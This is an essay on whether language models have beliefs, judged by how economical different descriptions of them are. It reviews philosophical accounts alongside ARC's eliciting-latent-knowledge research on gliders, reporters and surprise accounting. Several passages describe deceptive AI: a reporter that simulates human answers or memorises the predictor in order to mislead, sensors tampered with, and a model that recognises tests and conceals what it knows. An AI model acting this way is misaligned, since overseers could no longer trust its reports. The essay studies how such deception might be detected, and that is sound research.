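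Bennett's condition handles ELIZA quite well. The program produced its replies from a short script that picked out key words and turned the user's statements into questions. Anyone with the script could predict what it would say, and adding a desire to know the user better would only make the description longer. ELIZA also wouldn't have given a steady answer to the 40 wordings. So we can distinguish ELIZA from a modern chat model without relying on a feeling that one is more impressive.

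Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, argue that we can sometimes be right to say a model has real mental states. They treat people's readiness to say that a model believes or wants something as evidence that it does, though scientific findings could defeat that evidence. They think the attributions are most secure for states that don't require much. Their main example is Fodor's account of belief, on which a system needs only an internal state with the right content and causal role. A model that met these conditions would have a minimal but real kind of belief, though human belief may involve more. They are much more doubtful about consciousness.

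They include knowledge among the undemanding states, but their account of belief doesn't show that knowledge belongs there. Even if a model needs very little to believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, that belief is false, so it isn't knowledge. Fodor's conditions concern internal states, so 40 correct answers can't establish that a model meets them.

Henry Shevlin, one of the four authors, develops a related view in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026). He distinguishes deep mental concepts, such as nausea, which depend on particular bodily mechanisms, from shallow ones, such as belief, which depend mostly on what a system does. He also suggests treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, including how well a state responds to evidence and how freely it combines with other states. Human beliefs also vary in these ways. For example, people with Capgras delusion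 insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but don't seem to work out what else would have to be true if so.

This lets Shevlin answer the worry that a chess computer would also count as a believer. A chess computer's "beliefs" are about one game and can't be used for anything else, while a language model's cover almost everything that people put into words. Asking a question in the 40 wordings measures only how stable the answer is, so it can't show where a model falls on the other dimensions.

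### Continuing text as the training data would

A familiar objection is that a language model just continues text according to patterns in its training data. This is a design-stance description, and it is true of the first stage of training. Critics often conclude from it that talk of beliefs is unnecessary.

Shevlin replies with a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr, who held that a complex information-processing system needs explaining at several levels: what its task is, what procedure carries out the task, and how the hardware carries out the procedure. An explanation at one level doesn't compete with an explanation at another. If a complete account of the arithmetic inside a network ruled out beliefs, a complete account of the neurons inside a brain would rule them out too.

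Grzankowski and colleagues make a similar point about training. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both next-word prediction and a logic exercise. They add that "it predicts the next word" is too uninformative to replace an explanation in terms of beliefs, because it is true whatever the model says.

The 40 wordings support them. An observer told only that "it predicts the next word" still needs all 80 bits. But the objection can be strengthened. Someone who knows that the training text usually follows such questions with "Canberra" will predict the answers about as well as someone who attributes the belief, and in about as few bits. The two descriptions are compatible, but that doesn't settle whether the belief adds anything.

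An experimenter can distinguish the text hypothesis from the belief hypothesis by looking for cases where the usual text is wrong. Suppose the experimenter writes all 40 questions in the style of a careless travel blog, whose writers would answer Sydney 60% of the time and Canberra 30%. If the model answers Canberra 38 times and Sydney twice, encoding its answers takes about 67 bits under the text hypothesis and about 17 under the belief hypothesis. If the model mostly answers Sydney, the text hypothesis needs fewer bits.

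A defender of the objection may reply that the later stages of training also count, so the model continues text as a helpful assistant would. This is probably a better description of a chat model. But to use it, the observer has to know what a helpful assistant would write. A helpful assistant gives the true answer if it knows it, so the observer is still attributing a belief to the model.

Shevlin takes one version of the objection more seriously. Models sometimes say that they are happy, and their training fully explains this because human writing is full of such remarks. It would be a strange coincidence if the models were happy as well. Training also explains the answer "Canberra", but in that case people wrote that Canberra is the capital because it is, and the model learned the answer from what they wrote. This connection to the fact makes the answer more than a lucky guess, so the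 training history supports the claim that the model knows it. The remark about happiness has no such connection to any happiness in the model.

### The model and the characters it plays

A chat model can play almost any character. If it is told to play a tourist who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will give Sydney as the capital. Murray Shanahan and colleagues have therefore suggested that we understand a chat model as playing a role, much as we follow a character in a novel. We can say that the character believes something, and predict its next line, without supposing that anything really has the belief.

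The suggestion works well for some of the odder things models say. Shevlin describes an experiment in which Anthropic had a version of Claude run a small vending business in its offices. The model claimed to have visited an address in person, and promised to wear a blue blazer and a red tie when it delivered goods. If we assumed that the model believed it owned a blazer, we could predict only that it would say more about the blazer.

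Shevlin objects that a role needs a player. An actor can make a character sound angry because the actor really intends to and knows how angry people talk. If a chat model has no beliefs anywhere, he asks, why does it work so well to treat it as if it had some? Shanahan and colleagues recognise the difficulty, and Shevlin also refers to a manuscript about it by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. One possible answer is that a coherent story can emerge without an author, as in the Surrealists' game of exquisite corpse, where each player adds to a text after seeing only a fragment of it. Shevlin thinks this fits early models, whose voice and personality drifted, much better than current assistants, which keep a steady manner while searching the web and using tools.

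The number of bits that different attributions need suggests where to look for the player. Suppose the experimenter casts the model as a geography teacher in 20 of the 40 conversations and as the mistaken tourist in the other 20, and it says Canberra as the teacher and Sydney as the tourist. An observer who takes all the answers at face value, as coming from one believer who says Canberra half the time, needs about 74 bits. An observer who assumes that the model believes Canberra is the capital and plays its parts as described needs only two bits, plus those needed to state that assumption. The tourist's mistake needs no extra bits because it is in the instructions.

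But the instructions for the teacher don't say what the capital of Australia is, so the model has to supply the answer to play that part correctly. The same answer would work for a diplomat, a pilot or a quiz champion. So it makes sense to attribute the information to the model, which contributes it to every part, and the mistake about Sydney only to the tourist. The model needs to have the fact and be able to use it as the part requires, but this doesn't show that it has a personality of its own.

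Other philosophers locate the believer in the conversation. Chalmers writes in his abstract that the quasi-agents we talk to are virtual entities tied to conversation threads and their memory, rather than the abstract model or the machine that runs it. He compares them to the office workers in the television series *Severance*, who have one stream of memories at work and another at home. A reader commenting on the newsletter pauldfr goes further, suggesting that people started talking of role play because they mistakenly looked for one set of beliefs belonging to the whole model.

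Some beliefs must belong to a single conversation. If a user mentions that her sister lives in Perth, only that conversation contains anything that could count as believing it. It is less convincing to assign the belief that Canberra is Australia's capital to each conversation separately, because every conversation draws it from the same parameters. Treating a million conversations as separate agents that happen to hold that belief would mean repeating the same two bits a million times.

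### Answers that shift with the conversation

A small change in wording can change what a model says. Goldstein and Levinstein call this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires, and they suggest two possible replies.

According to the first reply, each conversation produces a new agent with its own beliefs and desires, so disagreement between conversations is harmless. But if there are 40 conversations with one answer each, stating 40 separate beliefs takes 80 bits, the same as listing the answers, so the beliefs don't shorten the description. The reply works only if the model is consistent within a conversation. Suppose the experimenter asks the question ten times in each conversation and the model always sticks to its first answer. Listing the 400 answers then takes 800 bits, while stating the 40 beliefs still takes 80. A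 defender of this reply should therefore want evidence from long conversations, because asking a single question in each can't show whether the model is consistent.

The second reply is that the answers vary because of something stable, such as a desire to please the user, which may lead the model to say things it doesn't believe. This reply could easily excuse any answer unless we can use it to predict which answers the model will give. Suppose the model says Canberra in only 16 of the 40 conversations, but in each of the other 24 the user had suggested another city and the model agreed. At a rate of 40%, attributing the belief alone saved almost no bits. If it takes 30 bits to state that the model goes along with the user's suggestions, the belief and this rule together take 32 bits and leave no exceptions.

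Even then, one can't tell from the answers whether the model has changed its mind or is being polite. To find out, one needs to see it act on its answer in a task where there is nobody to please. Jiayi Geng and colleagues did roughly this in a November 2025 study. They first asked models for their view on a question, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and gave them a related choice, such as disposable or reusable utensils. The models then argued about the question, faced attempts at persuasion, or read about and researched the subject. Afterwards, the researchers repeated the question and the choice. The models made the choice by calling a software tool, as an agent would.

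Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, report that the models' stated views shifted significantly and that their choices shifted accordingly. This counts against the idea that the models were only being agreeable in what they said, though a model could also choose its utensils to fit what it had just said. It also counts against treating every shift as noise. If the stated view always matches the choice, recording both takes one bit instead of two, before and after the conversation. But whether to ban plastics is a matter of opinion. A model that changed its mind about whether Canberra is Australia's capital after a few rounds of argument would be much more worrying, because the fact would not have changed.

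A change in a model's answers can be evidence that it has beliefs. Grace Helton argues that a system has a belief only if it can revise that belief in response to strong evidence. Although a chat model's parameters stay fixed while people use it, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that it does learn within a conversation. If they are right, a model shown a credible report that Australia had moved its capital ought to change its answer, and a high consistency score after that would count against its having a belief.

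Other lapses may have less to do with belief. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss the trouble models had counting the letter r in "strawberry". The models receive text in chunks that are often longer than a letter, so the problem resembles poor eyesight more than poor reasoning. People also make predictable mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although they know that it was Noah. Some models made the same mistake. Models have also failed on a changed version of the old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says that the injured boy is their son. When the riddle said that the mother had died instead, they still answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother.

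These comparisons show that one failure isn't enough reason to stop attributing a belief to the model. But each answer that the belief fails to predict still makes the description longer, whether the cause is a slip, a trick question or the absence of the belief. An explanation of the slips helps if we can also use it to predict when they will happen. For example, if we say that the model answers familiar riddles from memory without checking the details, we can correctly predict that it will be unreliable on altered riddles.

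### Whether behaviour has to come first

When a model's answers are hard to interpret, an alternative is to read its beliefs directly from the network. Goldstein and Levinstein think it is easier to find out what a model believes if beliefs are identified with internal states, because engineers can examine everything inside a model. Friedman and Duede disagree, arguing that current methods of this kind are too fragile and that researchers should start by studying what models do in many different settings.

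Researchers have tried to find a direction in a network's activations that separates true statements from false ones. One early probe, trained on affirmative statements, failed when others tested it on negated ones. Later work found directions that generalized much better, and Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark could make a large model treat a false statement as true by intervening on those directions. Other researchers found that two directions were needed, one of which depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negative.

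Friedman and Duede's first worry is that a probe for truth may have found something else, such as what experts generally believe, because the training labels would be nearly the same for both. Their main worry is that a probe that only sorts sentences into true and false is too coarse to distinguish believing a claim from accepting it. To accept a claim, in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. Acceptance depends on the practical situation, while belief should change only with the evidence. A model might accept that Sydney is the capital during a game whose rules require it. To tell whether the model also believes this, we can check whether it still sends the letter for parliament to Canberra.

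They want severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. The 40 wordings are a severe test of the idea that the model is guessing, since a guesser would have less than a one in 10²⁰ chance of saying Canberra 38 or more times. The wordings don't test the idea that the model merely accepts the answer. To test that, an experimenter has to change the stakes, the tools available, or what came earlier in the conversation.

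Friedman and Duede are right that probes alone are not enough. Probes of the taxi network found the current intersection, but only detours showed how poor the network's map was. Their comparison with electric fish makes the same point. Biologists had studied the animals' responses to electrical signals that covered the whole body. They did not realise that prey produce much narrower signals until they watched the fish hunt. This discovery led them to a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

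But the argument doesn't show that behaviour is less fragile. Someone who reports what experts believe will say Canberra in all 40 wordings, and will address the letter correctly too. To tell whether someone is reporting the truth or expert opinion, an experimenter needs cases where the experts are wrong, but in those cases the experimenter usually doesn't know the right answer either. Studying more behaviour won't remove this difficulty, and it won't help much with a model that recognises every test and conceals what it knows.

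The argument is also weaker against interventions than against probes. When Marks and Tegmark altered a model's activations and it began to treat a false statement as true, they were observing its behaviour under conditions no prompt could have produced. As with Othello-GPT's discs, researchers could change whatever seems to represent Australia's capital and see whether the quiz answers, the letter and the flight booking all change to match, even when the stakes differ. Friedman and Duede allow for this, since they want to combine studying behaviour with using tools to look inside the model.

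They also say that we can answer many practical questions without deciding whether models have beliefs. We can state Geng's results, for example, as changes in what models report and choose, and someone deciding whether to trust a model after a long conversation may need nothing more. But to predict what the model will do in a task that nobody has tried, we need to say what its earlier reports and choices have in common. We might say that it now thinks single-use plastics are harmful, and then check whether that correctly predicts what it does in the new task.

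## Gliders inside a predictor and the length of explanations

A belief attributed to a model may predict all its answers without explaining how the model produced any of them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which posed the vault problem, later proposed to approach it by finding the reason a predictor's outputs show some regularity, then checking whether the same reason applies in a new case. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* (2022) works through a small example in Conway's Game of Life.

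### Two sensors

A glider is a group of five live cells that regains its shape after four steps of the rule, one cell further along a diagonal. In ARC's example, scientists who don't know the rule observe a grid only through two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. At each step, each sensor reports whether its cell is live. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps, so if the two were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps. It actually does so on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often. The scientists suppose that some object travels from A to B and call it a glider, without knowing that it consists of cells.

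The delay easily passes Dennett's test for a real pattern. Anyone who knows about it can encode the two records using about 0.00054 fewer bits per step, or 536 fewer over a million steps. If the rule takes 40 bits to state, the bits saved exceed its length after about 75,000 steps. But "B often fires 100 steps after A" saves exactly as many bits as "an object takes 100 steps to get from A to B". With only two sensors, positing an object unifies nothing, so in Bennett's terms the scientists have no reason yet to mention one.

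Next, the scientists train a model to predict the readings. ARC supposes that the trained model works by turning on each cell of a large grid with probability 10%, running the rule for 1,000 steps and printing the readings the two sensors would give. The model's output has the same excess of delayed pairs as the real readings, so the scientists expect something in the model to correspond to gliders.

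To find it, they look for a heuristic argument, an explanation that estimates how often something happens without proving it. The crudest one treats all cells as independent. Each cell starts on with probability 10%, and the estimate is about 5% after one step and about 0.75% after two. The calculation is exact for the first step but wrong after that, because neighbouring cells are no longer independent. This argument also treats the sensors as independent, so it doesn't explain the delayed pairs.

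A better argument adds a particular sequence of events. The chance that the five cells of a glider appear at a given place at the start is about 0.004%. (Five given cells are all on with probability 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, and a glider goes through four shapes as it moves, which would account for the figure.) The cells ahead of it are probably empty. If it starts on the right diagonal, running the rule shows that it crosses A and then, 25 × 4 = 100 steps later, B. Delayed pairs should therefore occur on about 0.004% of steps. That is 40 times the rate expected if A and B were independent, but less than half the true rate, partly because gliders can also form later.

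### Whether this one was a glider

About one of the hundred or so delayed pairs in a million steps will be a coincidence. Its readings may be indistinguishable from those of the other 99, so an observer who sees only the readings can say at best that any given pair is 99% likely to involve a glider.

According to the argument, pairs are common because a glider's five cells often appear in the right place and nothing gets in the way. This explanation allows a better test of a new pair. ARC proposes checking whether both things happened in that run of the model. A coincidence fails the check even if it produces the same readings as a glider would.

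The same approach distinguishes between predictors. A second model might have no grid and simply print firings of A at random, follow each with a delayed firing of B 10% of the time, and add enough stray firings of B to make up its total. An outside observer could describe the two models' delayed pairs in the same words and save the same number of bits. Dennett requires only that a pattern help the observer to predict, so by his test it is equally good to describe either model in terms of gliders. But an explanation of the second model's output would mention an instruction to print a delayed signal, and no glider. This seems the right result if the question is what a predictor represents, and not just what helps us to predict it.

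Unlike the Othello experimenters, ARC's scientists don't need to know in advance what to look for, because the argument identifies the relevant cells. In this example, a person could read the argument and see that a glider is a pattern of five cells. Nobody could probably do the same for a model with trillions of parameters, so ARC wanted a check that a computer could run on an explanation no human understands. ARC was only "tentatively optimistic" that one can always ask how far a general argument covers a particular case.

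*Heuristic Arguments*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes finding the features that explain why a model does well in training and then looking for outliers among those features. It gives two reasons not to skip the explanation and search the activations directly. A direct search treats all directions in the activations as equally important, although some affect the model's behaviour much more than others. It may also miss anomalies that depend on a combination of activations, such as the product of three of them.

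### The simplest argument and any argument

A fuller argument would list several ways to get a delayed pair. In ARC's illustration, a glider produces one on 0.004% of steps, coincidence on 0.0001%, and an acorn on 0.000001%. An acorn is another small pattern, which expands as it runs and might set off both sensors, though ARC isn't sure that it can. If the scientists accept every pair that the full argument covers, they will count coincidences and acorns as gliders. Coincidences contribute nothing to the correlation between the sensors, so the scientists can exclude them by asking for an explanation of that correlation. But acorns contribute a little. For example, gliders might account for 99.99% of the correlation and acorns for the other 0.01%.

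ARC's first idea was to take the simplest argument that accounts for most of the correlation, say 99.9%, hoping this would leave out rare cases like the acorn. ARC still thought this worked better than other ways of favouring an honest reporter, but no longer believed it always worked, and turned to something else.

The simplest argument could fail to single out gliders. An argument about gliders has to specify the glider's cells. Another approach is to take every small cluster of live cells, run the rule on each, and add up the cases in which both sensors fire. This argument specifies no pattern, so it could well be shorter, but it covers acorns as readily as gliders. The scientists would then have an excellent explanation of the correlation that doesn't contain the distinction they care about.

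ARC instead proposed a test that does not depend on the length of the argument. The test is to search for *any* argument that accounts for at least 99.9% of the correlation in training and does not cover the new case. If such an argument exists, the new case is possibly not a glider. An acorn always fails this test, because an argument can leave out acorns and still account for 99.99% of the correlation. An ordinary glider should pass, because an argument that leaves out gliders accounts for almost none of it.

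But dropping the preference for short arguments causes a new problem. Suppose that in the new case four particular cells were on at the start, which is true of only one starting grid in 10,000. One can split the argument about gliders into two, one for grids in which those four cells are on and one for all other grids. The second argument still accounts for about 99.99% of the correlation but doesn't cover the new case. One can make a similar split for any new case, so the test would flag every one.

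A preference for simplicity would help here, because the condition about the four cells makes the argument longer without explaining anything. ARC hoped for a remedy based on the structure of arguments instead. Perhaps an argument that never uses one of its assumptions should also count as covering cases where that assumption is false. Another idea was to start with a single argument and consider only its parts, so that nobody can add new conditions. ARC found both ideas plausible but had not shown that either works.

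### Glider guns and strawberries

A glider gun is a pattern that emits one glider after another. If one forms at random and its gliders cross both sensors, each delayed pair is plainly due to a glider. But the argument that explains the training data begins with five cells that appear by chance at the start and doesn't need to mention guns, so the new test flags them. ARC agrees that a gun is an anomaly, but the scientists wanted a glider detector. They can't always fix this by adding guns to the training data, because guns might exist only in worlds with advanced AI systems that could also tamper with the sensors, so nobody could label the examples reliably.

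ARC suggested looking for the *latest* common cause of the two firings. The explanations must now cover the correlation in training, A's firing in the new case and B's firing in the new case. The case is suspect if some explanation covers all three without covering the connection between A and B in that case. When a gun emits the glider, it is hard to explain why B fired without mentioning the glider that had just crossed A, so the case should pass. If one glider crosses A and an unrelated glider crosses B, each firing can be explained separately, and the case fails. It also fails if a glider crosses A and crashes, and a new glider then forms nearby and continues to B. ARC was unsure whether this could be made precise, since it is unclear what a correlation in a single case is.

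The same reasoning applies to ordinary objects. For an AI system that has to put a strawberry on a plate, ARC would identify strawberries as whatever normally explains why red colour, seeds, flavour and so on occur together. A strawberry that a robot picks in a field should count, but a convincing imitation doesn't. An atom-for-atom replica doesn't count either, because its properties occur together only because a machine copied them. ARC at first thought that excluding the replica was a flaw, but came to think it was exactly right.

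This is a large departure from Dennett. A perfect replica supports all the predictions that the original does, so he would have no reason to treat them differently. For the vault, ARC's approach seems better, because whether the stone on the pedestal is the owner's diamond depends on where it came from, however good the substitute. But the glider gun is then a problem, because the difference there is also in the history. The method has to include enough history to exclude the fake but not so much that it excludes the gun, and the idea of a good explanation doesn't determine how much that is.

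### When the shorter reporter is the wrong one

Christiano and colleagues used the Game of Life in 2021 to compare the lengths of two reporters. Their predictor uses the game's rule and keeps a probability for every possible history of the grid. The human observers see only how many cells are on in each square of 1,000 by 1,000 cells. From these counts they have learned to recognise a few kinds of object, such as a "D", which has size 5 and moves diagonally, and an "E", which has size 13 and moves in a straight line at twice the speed. They class confusing regions as "Active" or "Stable", and an active region emits a D on 2% of steps and an E on 0.1%.

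Suppose someone asks how likely a D is to be at a certain place and time. The direct translator looks up the pattern of cells that makes a D and adds the probabilities of all the predictor's histories that contain this pattern at that place and time. The human simulator works out which counts the humans would see in each history, infers from these what a human would believe, and reports that. The two reporters agree whenever the counts are enough to determine what is there.

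To do this, the direct translator must store the cell pattern of every object, which takes a number of bits proportional to the number of cells. The human simulator must store what humans know about each object's behaviour, such as its size, speed and origin, and this grows more slowly. Suppose there are five kinds of object, and each one's behaviour takes 60 bits to describe, or 300 bits in total. A glider fits in a three-by-three square of cells, so its pattern takes nine bits. Five patterns of about that size take fewer than 100 bits, so the direct translator is shorter. If each object instead fills a region of 1,000 cells, the patterns take 5,000 bits. The descriptions of behaviour need only somewhat larger numbers, perhaps ten more bits per object, so they take 350 bits. Since both reporters answer every training question correctly, the minimum description length principle now selects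 the human simulator.

A penalty on computing time doesn't help either. The time it takes to check a pattern grows in proportion to the number of cells, whereas Christiano and colleagues assume that humans observe larger objects more coarsely, so the time human inference takes grows more slowly.

Large patterns are often regular, and regular patterns have short descriptions. If an object of 1,000 cells consists of one small part repeated many times, its pattern takes far fewer than 1,000 bits to describe. But Christiano and colleagues claim only that the objects *could* be complicated enough for the human simulator to be shorter. That is enough for their purpose, because they wanted a training method that works however the predictor represents the world. The objects in an actual network might be simpler, but someone who has the network couldn't tell from the length of a reporter alone.

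### Using the reporter to compress the predictor

These sums count only the reporter, but Christiano and colleagues also considered counting the predictor. A direct translator is like a dictionary for one predictor's variables. It might check whether the diamond is in the room by testing whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. That test would produce nonsense with a predictor that used those variables for something else. A human simulator needs only the variables that represent the video, so it works with any predictor that represents the video in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore proposed penalising a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works well with, as well as for its complexity or computing time. Roughly, a reporter works well with a predictor if its answers look plausible to a human who sees the predictions.

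The proposal amounts to a form of compression. If a reporter R works with only one in 2ᵏ predictors, then someone who has R needs k fewer bits to specify the predictor P. The quantity to minimise is

L(R) + L(P | R),

the length of the reporter plus the length of the predictor given the reporter. The direct translator may be long, but its bits do double duty, because they also describe how the predictor represents the world. The human simulator says very little about this, so the predictor still has to be described almost from scratch.

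The counterexample is a dishonest reporter that has memorised the predictor. Before each answer it makes a random spot check, and if the predictor differs from the memorised one, it answers nonsensically. Otherwise it answers as a human simulator would. This reporter works with exactly one predictor, so it does as well as possible on the new penalty. The memorised description is the only substantial addition to the reporter's length, and it is small if the predictor has a short description.

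Let T be the direct translator and S the human simulator. The dishonest reporter takes about L(S) + L(P) bits and leaves nothing more to say about the predictor. The total for the direct translator can't be less than L(T), even if the translator specifies the predictor completely. So the wrong reporter wins whenever

L(T) > L(S) + L(P).

The rule of the Game of Life takes 18 bits. With the figures for large objects, the direct translator takes 5,000 bits and the dishonest reporter about 368. A predictor that simulates atoms might be similar, with an enormous number of variables that all obey a few laws.

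The 368 bits leave out the probabilities of the starting grids. A realistic predictor must also encode which arrangements of atoms are likely, including those that make up people, which could take a great many bits. Christiano and colleagues doubted that these extra bits would rescue the proposal, because a human simulator describes the human part of the predictor just as well as a direct translator does. They didn't consider the matter settled, however.

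They also considered shortening the translator. A reporter could store a few things that people know about diamonds, such as that they are rare, hard and sparkly and occur in the earth's mantle, instead of exactly which arrangements of particles are diamonds. It would then search the predictor for something that fits. This takes few bits however complicated diamonds are at the level of particles. But a human simulator's answers also fit what people know about diamonds, so one has to exclude the simulator from the search in advance, and it is unclear whether there is a simple way to do that.

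In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* reports that Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and separately an entrant called "P", proposed compressing the predictor's internal state before the reporter sees it. The compressed state should contain enough information to answer a large set of questions but too little to reconstruct the video, so that a reporter couldn't use it to work out what a human would believe.

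ARC's counterexample was a compression that uses a human simulator. It could calculate what a human would conclude about each question and store only these conclusions, in as few bits as possible. This would beat any honest compression because it could throw away everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to humans. ARC was not sure that anyone could compute such an encoding, since the obvious method has to go through every possible world.

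All these attempts have a similar weakness. They measure length against questions and answers that humans understand, and the shortest way to reproduce what humans would say may be to model humans.

### Surprise accounting

One can also measure an explanation of why a network behaves as it does, instead of a reporter that answers questions about it. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes to do this in bits. The total has two parts:

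total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first part counts how many things in the explanation just happened to work out. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation.

The post illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Its eight inputs feed into both a top half and a bottom half, and a final gate combines the two. The output is TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 possible input combinations. Without an explanation, each output could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits.

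Noticing that the final gate is an OR helps a little, because an OR gives TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs. Stating this takes one bit, since the gate might have been an AND, and leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106 bits, of surprise. Describing how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond takes another 15 bits. This correspondence makes the halves disagree slightly more often than chance, which raises the probability of TRUE to 0.78125, but the total of explanation and surprise hardly changes. The AND gates in the top half also match OR gates in the bottom half, and vice versa. Describing this takes seven more bits and implies that the bottom half is exactly the negation of the top half. Since a statement or its negation is always true, no surprise remains.

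| Explanation | Cost of explanation (bits) | Surprise left (bits) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates correspond as well | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates correspond as well | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An outside observer could describe the outputs much more briefly as "always TRUE". That description is perfect by Dennett's standard, but it also fits a circuit that ignores its inputs. It doesn't explain why this particular circuit, full of gates that seem to depend on the inputs, never outputs FALSE. Surprise accounting addresses that question, so the 23 bits and the few bits for "always TRUE" measure different things. Likewise, "it believes that Canberra is the capital" may predict a chat model's answers in very few bits without explaining how its parameters produce them.

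According to ARC, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of how a network recalls memorised facts if no other explanation has a lower total. This may well be true of countries' capitals, because little about Australia would lead anyone to expect the name "Canberra". A table inside a network doesn't count against knowledge, as long as the network can use each entry in many different tasks.

As with Dennett's dots, the totals depend on the language. Noticing the OR gate takes only one bit because ARC assumed the gate was either AND or OR. If it could have been any of the 16 two-input gates, the same observation would take four bits. The difference doesn't affect the result when there are 256 bits to explain, but for a large network it is far from clear what the alternatives are.

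### Proofs, activations and weights

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which ARC supported, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others measured explanations by the length of proofs. They trained a small network to pick the largest of several numbers, then proved lower bounds on its accuracy. A brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy but is very long because it checks every input. For four numbers from 1 to 64, it would have to check about 16.8 million inputs. Proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work. Between these extremes, proofs that used more of the network's structure gave better bounds for the same length. The researchers were compressing the verification of the network's outputs, and ARC took the result as a clear sign that shorter proofs reflect better understanding.

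ARC nevertheless thought that such guarantees were unworkable for large networks. A proof must allow for every way parts of a network might interact, including ways that have nothing to do with the network's success, and these allowances add up until the bound is nearly useless. A heuristic explanation assumes no further interaction until someone points one out. Mathematicians reason like this when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, which nobody has proved. For the network that picks the largest number, ARC's heuristic explanation gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were. But a heuristic explanation's conclusion may change if someone finds more structure, so it would miss a deceptive mechanism that nobody has noticed.

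Other researchers have applied description length to a network's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers usually train it to reconstruct the activations accurately with as few active features as possible, which favours enormous dictionaries, in the extreme case with a separate feature for each input. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024), by Kola Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce and Lee Sharkey, instead counts the bits needed to communicate the activations. If 40 features out of 16,384 are active, naming them takes 40 × 14 = 560 bits, and their strengths and the remaining errors take more. On images of handwritten digits, Ayonrinde and his colleagues found that features for line segments gave a better description than either whole memorised digits or tiny fragments.

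Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues then decomposed the weights themselves in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). Their method splits a network's parameters into components that add up to the original. It aims for components that are as simple as possible, with the network needing as few of them as possible for any one input. The method recovered the mechanisms that the researchers had built into small networks, but they acknowledged that it was hard to apply to larger networks.

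None of these results settles what a language model knows. A short description of the activations, like the output of a probe, may include information that the network never uses. Decomposing the weights comes closer, because it concerns what the network does with its input, but a simple component needn't correspond to a fact that a person would recognise.

### From short explanations to accurate estimates

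The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since put less weight on how short an explanation is. *Competing with sampling* (2025) allows an explanation to be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to humans. Its length must stay within a fixed multiple of the number of parameters, but ARC does not try to minimise it. The explanation only has to let an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs for the same time would. In its *Research update*, ARC compares such an algorithm to a program that checks proofs, except that the algorithm takes arguments about a quantity and returns an estimate of it.

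Knowing how a system is structured can greatly reduce the number of cases needed for such estimates. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, and each holds once in a million cases. The probability of a report is 10⁻¹⁸, so measuring it directly would take about 10¹⁸ random cases. Someone who knows how the detector works can estimate the probability of each condition separately, using about three million cases in all, and multiply the results.

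ARC's method is quite unlike Dennett's because its estimate must come from the structure of the network. Suppose an explanation gives an average output of 0, and the algorithm then runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Most people would conclude that the output is nearly always 1. ARC's algorithm must return 100/2ⁿ, because it has no structural reason to think that the other inputs behave like these. Someone who takes the intentional stance can generalize from observed behavior alone. After hearing "Canberra" in 40 conversations, they expect to hear it in the next one, without knowing anything about the parameters.

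An explanation could simply state the correct average without explaining it. To prevent this, ARC has the algorithm estimate averages in many randomly chosen contexts, so a single number isn't enough. ARC also hopes to find explanations during training, using a second algorithm that follows the changes in the network and takes about as long as the training itself. On its website, ARC had earlier called finding explanations a relatively unambitious goal, and argued that if even this proved intractable, interpretability in general would face an obstacle.

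So far the method works for networks that haven't learned anything. In the more recent *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC estimates the average output of simple networks with random weights without running them. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, its best algorithms were more accurate than sampling over a very wide range of amounts of computation, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations. They often took longer to run, because nobody had seriously tried to optimise them for the hardware. In some cases they also estimated the probability of an event a hundred times too rare for sampling to detect, with an error of less than 30%.

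The algorithms rely on the weights being random, and ARC has yet to extend them to trained networks. One idea is to find a more structured probability distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. This would be another form of compression, since the distribution would amount to a short description of the weights. ARC doubts that it would work in quite this form, because a network might begin by scrambling its weights with a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. One would then need a short description of the scrambled result instead. Currently, nobody can run the glider test on a trained language model.

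### What the different tests describe

Dennett's test and these methods all ask for economical descriptions, but they count different things.

| Method | What it describes | Who uses the description | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett's test | A system's behaviour | An outside observer | The rule and its exceptions, which together must be shorter than the bit map |
| The glider test | The reason for a correlation in a predictor's output | A program that checks new cases | Nothing for length, once ARC gave up on the simplest argument |
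| Compressing the predictor | A reporter and a predictor together | A training procedure that has to choose a reporter | The bits of the reporter, plus those of the predictor given the reporter |
| Surprise accounting | Why a network has the outputs it has | Someone who has the network's parameters | The coincidences in the explanation, plus the surprise that is left |
| Compact proofs | A guarantee of accuracy | Someone who checks the proof | The length of the proof, against how tight the bound is |
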